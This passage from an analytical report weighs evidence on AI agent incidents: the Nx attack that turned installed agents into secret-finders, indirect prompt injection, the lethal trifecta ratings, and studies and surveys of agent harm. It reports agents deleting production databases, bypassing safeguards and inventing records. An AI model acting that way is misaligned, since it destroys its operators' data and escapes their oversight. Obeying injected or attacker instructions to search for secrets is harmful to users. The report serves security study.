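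The attacker used those few credentials to enter some of Cursor's business tools, and from there reached archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. It was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

This was a confirmed theft of secrets from agents' records, though the attacker used a stolen key rather than prompt injection. The bucket was read-only, which did not protect the secrets. Cursor has since expanded its scanning for stored secrets. Foma would prefer software to remove secrets before saving a record, since a scan finds them only after they are stored.

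### Cyera's count of public incidents

Individual cases do not show how common leaks are. Halamish and Tokarev looked beyond leaks and tried to find out how often AI agents harm the organisations that use them. They collected 7,246 public records, dated from September 2023 to May 2026, from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions of software failures.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed and adjusted the results by hand. They do not report how often they changed the model's results. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, about 5% of the records. According to the study's main findings, an AI system caused direct harm with no outside attacker in 188 of these cases.

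The table shows the study's categories. Halamish and Tokarev did not record each agent's permissions, so the last column is inferred from their descriptions.

| Category | Incidents | Would read-only access have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed safeguards or excess privileges | 59 | Depends on the case |
| Data and secrets exposure | 22 | Rarely |
| Deletion and code destruction | 65 | Nearly always |
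| Service and physical disruption | 30 | Sometimes |
| Silent integrity failure, such as invented records | 23 | Sometimes |
| Financial harm | 19 | Sometimes |

Deletion accounts for 30% of the incidents in the table, three times the share for data exposure. This is the best available evidence for withholding write permission.

The totals are less reliable. Halamish and Tokarev group the last four rows as "real-world damage", with 137 incidents, so their three main categories add up to 218. That matches neither the 344 relevant cases nor the 188 without an attacker. The sum could reach 218 if some of the 188 incidents fell into more than one category, but they do not mention any overlap. They also describe the 188 once as cases without an attacker and once as cases that involved companies' production systems.

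The study lists 22 incidents of data and secrets exposure, but the passage discussing them gives 18 for "data loss". The sentence containing the second figure is missing its beginning, so an editor may have cut some text and left an old number behind.

Some of these 22 incidents may not be leaks by agents. For example, an AI customer service system at Sears exposed 3.7 million customer records, but Halamish and Tokarev attribute the exposure to a publicly accessible database or a similar connection, so anyone could have read the records without using the agent.

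The financial category is similarly broad. It includes an agent that lost 62% of its capital by trading, which a read-only agent could not have done. It also includes the three reports of $47,000 loops, two of which almost certainly describe the same event.

The study found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. Halamish and Tokarev link the rise to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, but greater interest in such stories would also have increased the number of public reports.

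### The Cloud Security Alliance survey

Surveys can reach companies that would never publish an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 for *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), and 65% of them reported at least one incident related to AI agents in the previous year.

According to The Paypers, a news site, 61% of the surveyed organisations that had an incident reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses. That means about 40% of the whole sample reported data exposure and 23% financial losses.

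The announcement from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) does not define "incident", so a respondent could have counted a theft of customer records, a password in an internal log or an agent that opened the wrong folder. An agent also need not have caused an incident "related" to it.

The results suggest that respondents used an unusual definition. About 272 organisations had incidents, but none reported an incident without a material effect on the business. It would be surprising if every one of them had a harmful incident. Respondents may have counted only events that did damage, or the questionnaire may have set a low threshold for damage.

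Claw Times, citing Infosecurity Magazine, adds that 41% reported unintended actions in business processes and 31% reported delays in services. With these included, the affected organisations reported an average of about two kinds of harm each. The 35% figure for financial loss is not a measure of resource exhaustion, because the loss could be a stolen payment, a large token bill or the cost of staff time.

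Token Security, which sells software for managing the accounts that programs and agents use, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Token Security benefits if companies believe that agent incidents are common, which makes the missing definition more troubling. But the survey could also have missed incidents, because 82% of respondents had found agents they did not know about.

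In another survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance ran for the security company Zenity, 47% of respondents reported an agent security incident in the past year. *Only 11% of Production AI Agents Pass Security Tests* cites a survey of 919 organisations by the software company Gravitee that put the share at 88%. Chance cannot explain the gap between 65% and 88% in samples of this size, so the surveys probably differed in their questions or in who answered them. They are evidence that many companies believe they have had a problem with an agent, but they don't establish a precise rate.

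### A rating of 100 agents

Another way to estimate the risk is to count how many products have the features an attacker needs. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, rated 100 agents from ten categories, including coding tools, browser agents and office assistants. They found the lethal trifecta in 98. The exceptions were a general assistant and a data engineering agent.

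The ratings come from public evidence such as vendors' documentation, published flaws and outside research. According to the project's website, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, the rating is not a penetration test or a hands-on audit. It therefore measures a product's documented capabilities, and the raters did not try to steal data from all 100 agents.

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* defines the trifecta as Willison does, with an outbound channel as the third condition. But when Neelou and colleagues report the 98% result, they describe the third condition as the ability to "execute tools". An agent can run a query tool without an outbound channel, so the looser wording could cover agents that the stricter definition excludes.

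The rating also assumes each product's default configuration. A company that turns off web access or narrows an agent's permissions may remove part of the trifecta, while one that adds connectors may complete it. The 98% therefore applies to the selected products as shipped, and the share among agents that companies run may differ.

Adversa AI, which sells security testing and protection for agents, led the project. All three named authors list it as an affiliation, though people from other organisations also contributed. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) nevertheless attributes the report to "independent researchers".

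Adversa AI's announcement, *AIRQ* (2026), describes 98% of the agents as "critically vulnerable out of the box", which goes further than the evidence. The trifecta makes a leak possible, but an attack still has to succeed. In the laboratory tests, attack success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the attack. The rating is good evidence that the conditions necessary for a leak are common, which fits the variety of products in which researchers have found leaks.

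### Criminal use of indirect prompt injection

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools that use indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Mandiant has responded to attacks by a group that used prompt injection to manipulate coding assistants. These reports are evidence of preparation and attempts, but neither establishes that an agent disclosed private data.

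The clearest confirmed theft involving agents began on 26 August 2025, when attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software (Docker, *Coding Agent Horror Stories*). Developers download Nx about four million times a week. The malicious code checked whether the victim had an AI agent installed and, if so, used it to search for files likely to contain secrets (Okta, *The s1ngularity attack*). The attack leaked 2,349 credentials for GitHub, cloud services and AI platforms (OffSeq, *Malicious Nx Packages in ‘s1ngularity’ Attack Leaked 2,349 GitHub, Cloud, and AI*).

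The attackers' code was already running on the victims' computers and instructed the agents directly, so the attack was not strictly indirect prompt injection. The code could also have searched the files without an agent, and the total does not show how many credentials the agents helped to find. Still, withholding write permission would not have stopped the agents from finding the files, because their part in the attack was to read.

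No confirmed theft of a company's data through indirect prompt injection has appeared in public reports. Neelou and colleagues similarly write that confirmed attacks on agents are concentrated in the supply chain (the packages, connectors and platforms that agents depend on), and that attack chains starting with prompt injection come mostly from laboratories and authorised tests. OWASP's incident data is consistent with this, since prompt injection would not have made the top ten.

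This makes it less likely that such thefts were already widespread and easy to detect by late 2026. It is weaker evidence about thefts that victims would have trouble noticing, such as those EchoLeak made possible.

### Which incidents become public

People notice a deletion quickly. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Halamish and Tokarev, customers' reservations disappeared and recovery took more than two days. PocketOS could hardly have kept the deletion secret, and its founder warned others publicly.

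A large bill also gets noticed because someone has to pay or dispute it. Copying a password leaves the original in place and may cause no visible damage. Halamish and Tokarev expect that leaks and access control failures are heavily under-reported, since a company may not notice them, may fix them quietly or may consider them too minor to disclose.

Cyera's data contains 65 deletions and 22 leaks, but deletions may appear more common only because they are more likely to become public. If a deletion were about three times as likely as a leak to become public, the two would be equally common. Nobody has measured this difference, so it is unclear from the data which is more common.

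The Cloud Security Alliance survey suggests that public records may understate leaks. Data exposure was the most common harm in the survey but made up only 10% of the incidents in Cyera's categories. The comparison is rough because the survey counted organisations, each of which could report several harms, while Cyera counted incidents. Security staff may also have reported exposures in which no data left the company.

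Other biases make agents look more dangerous. Companies that have had an incident may be more willing to answer a survey about incidents, and the businesses behind all three projects sell security products. In Adversa AI's rating, a published flaw raises an agent's risk score, so a popular, widely tested agent can look worse than an obscure, untested one. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge this and advise buyers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked.

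None of the three projects reports on read-only agents separately. The survey's published results do not break incidents down by permission, and Cyera sorted its cases by the harm they caused. Neelou and colleagues argue that whether an agent can read, write or run programs is one of the best guides to its risk, but they did not score agents on that basis. Calculating how often read-only agents leak data would also require knowing how many are in use, and 82% of the organisations surveyed had found agents missing from their records.
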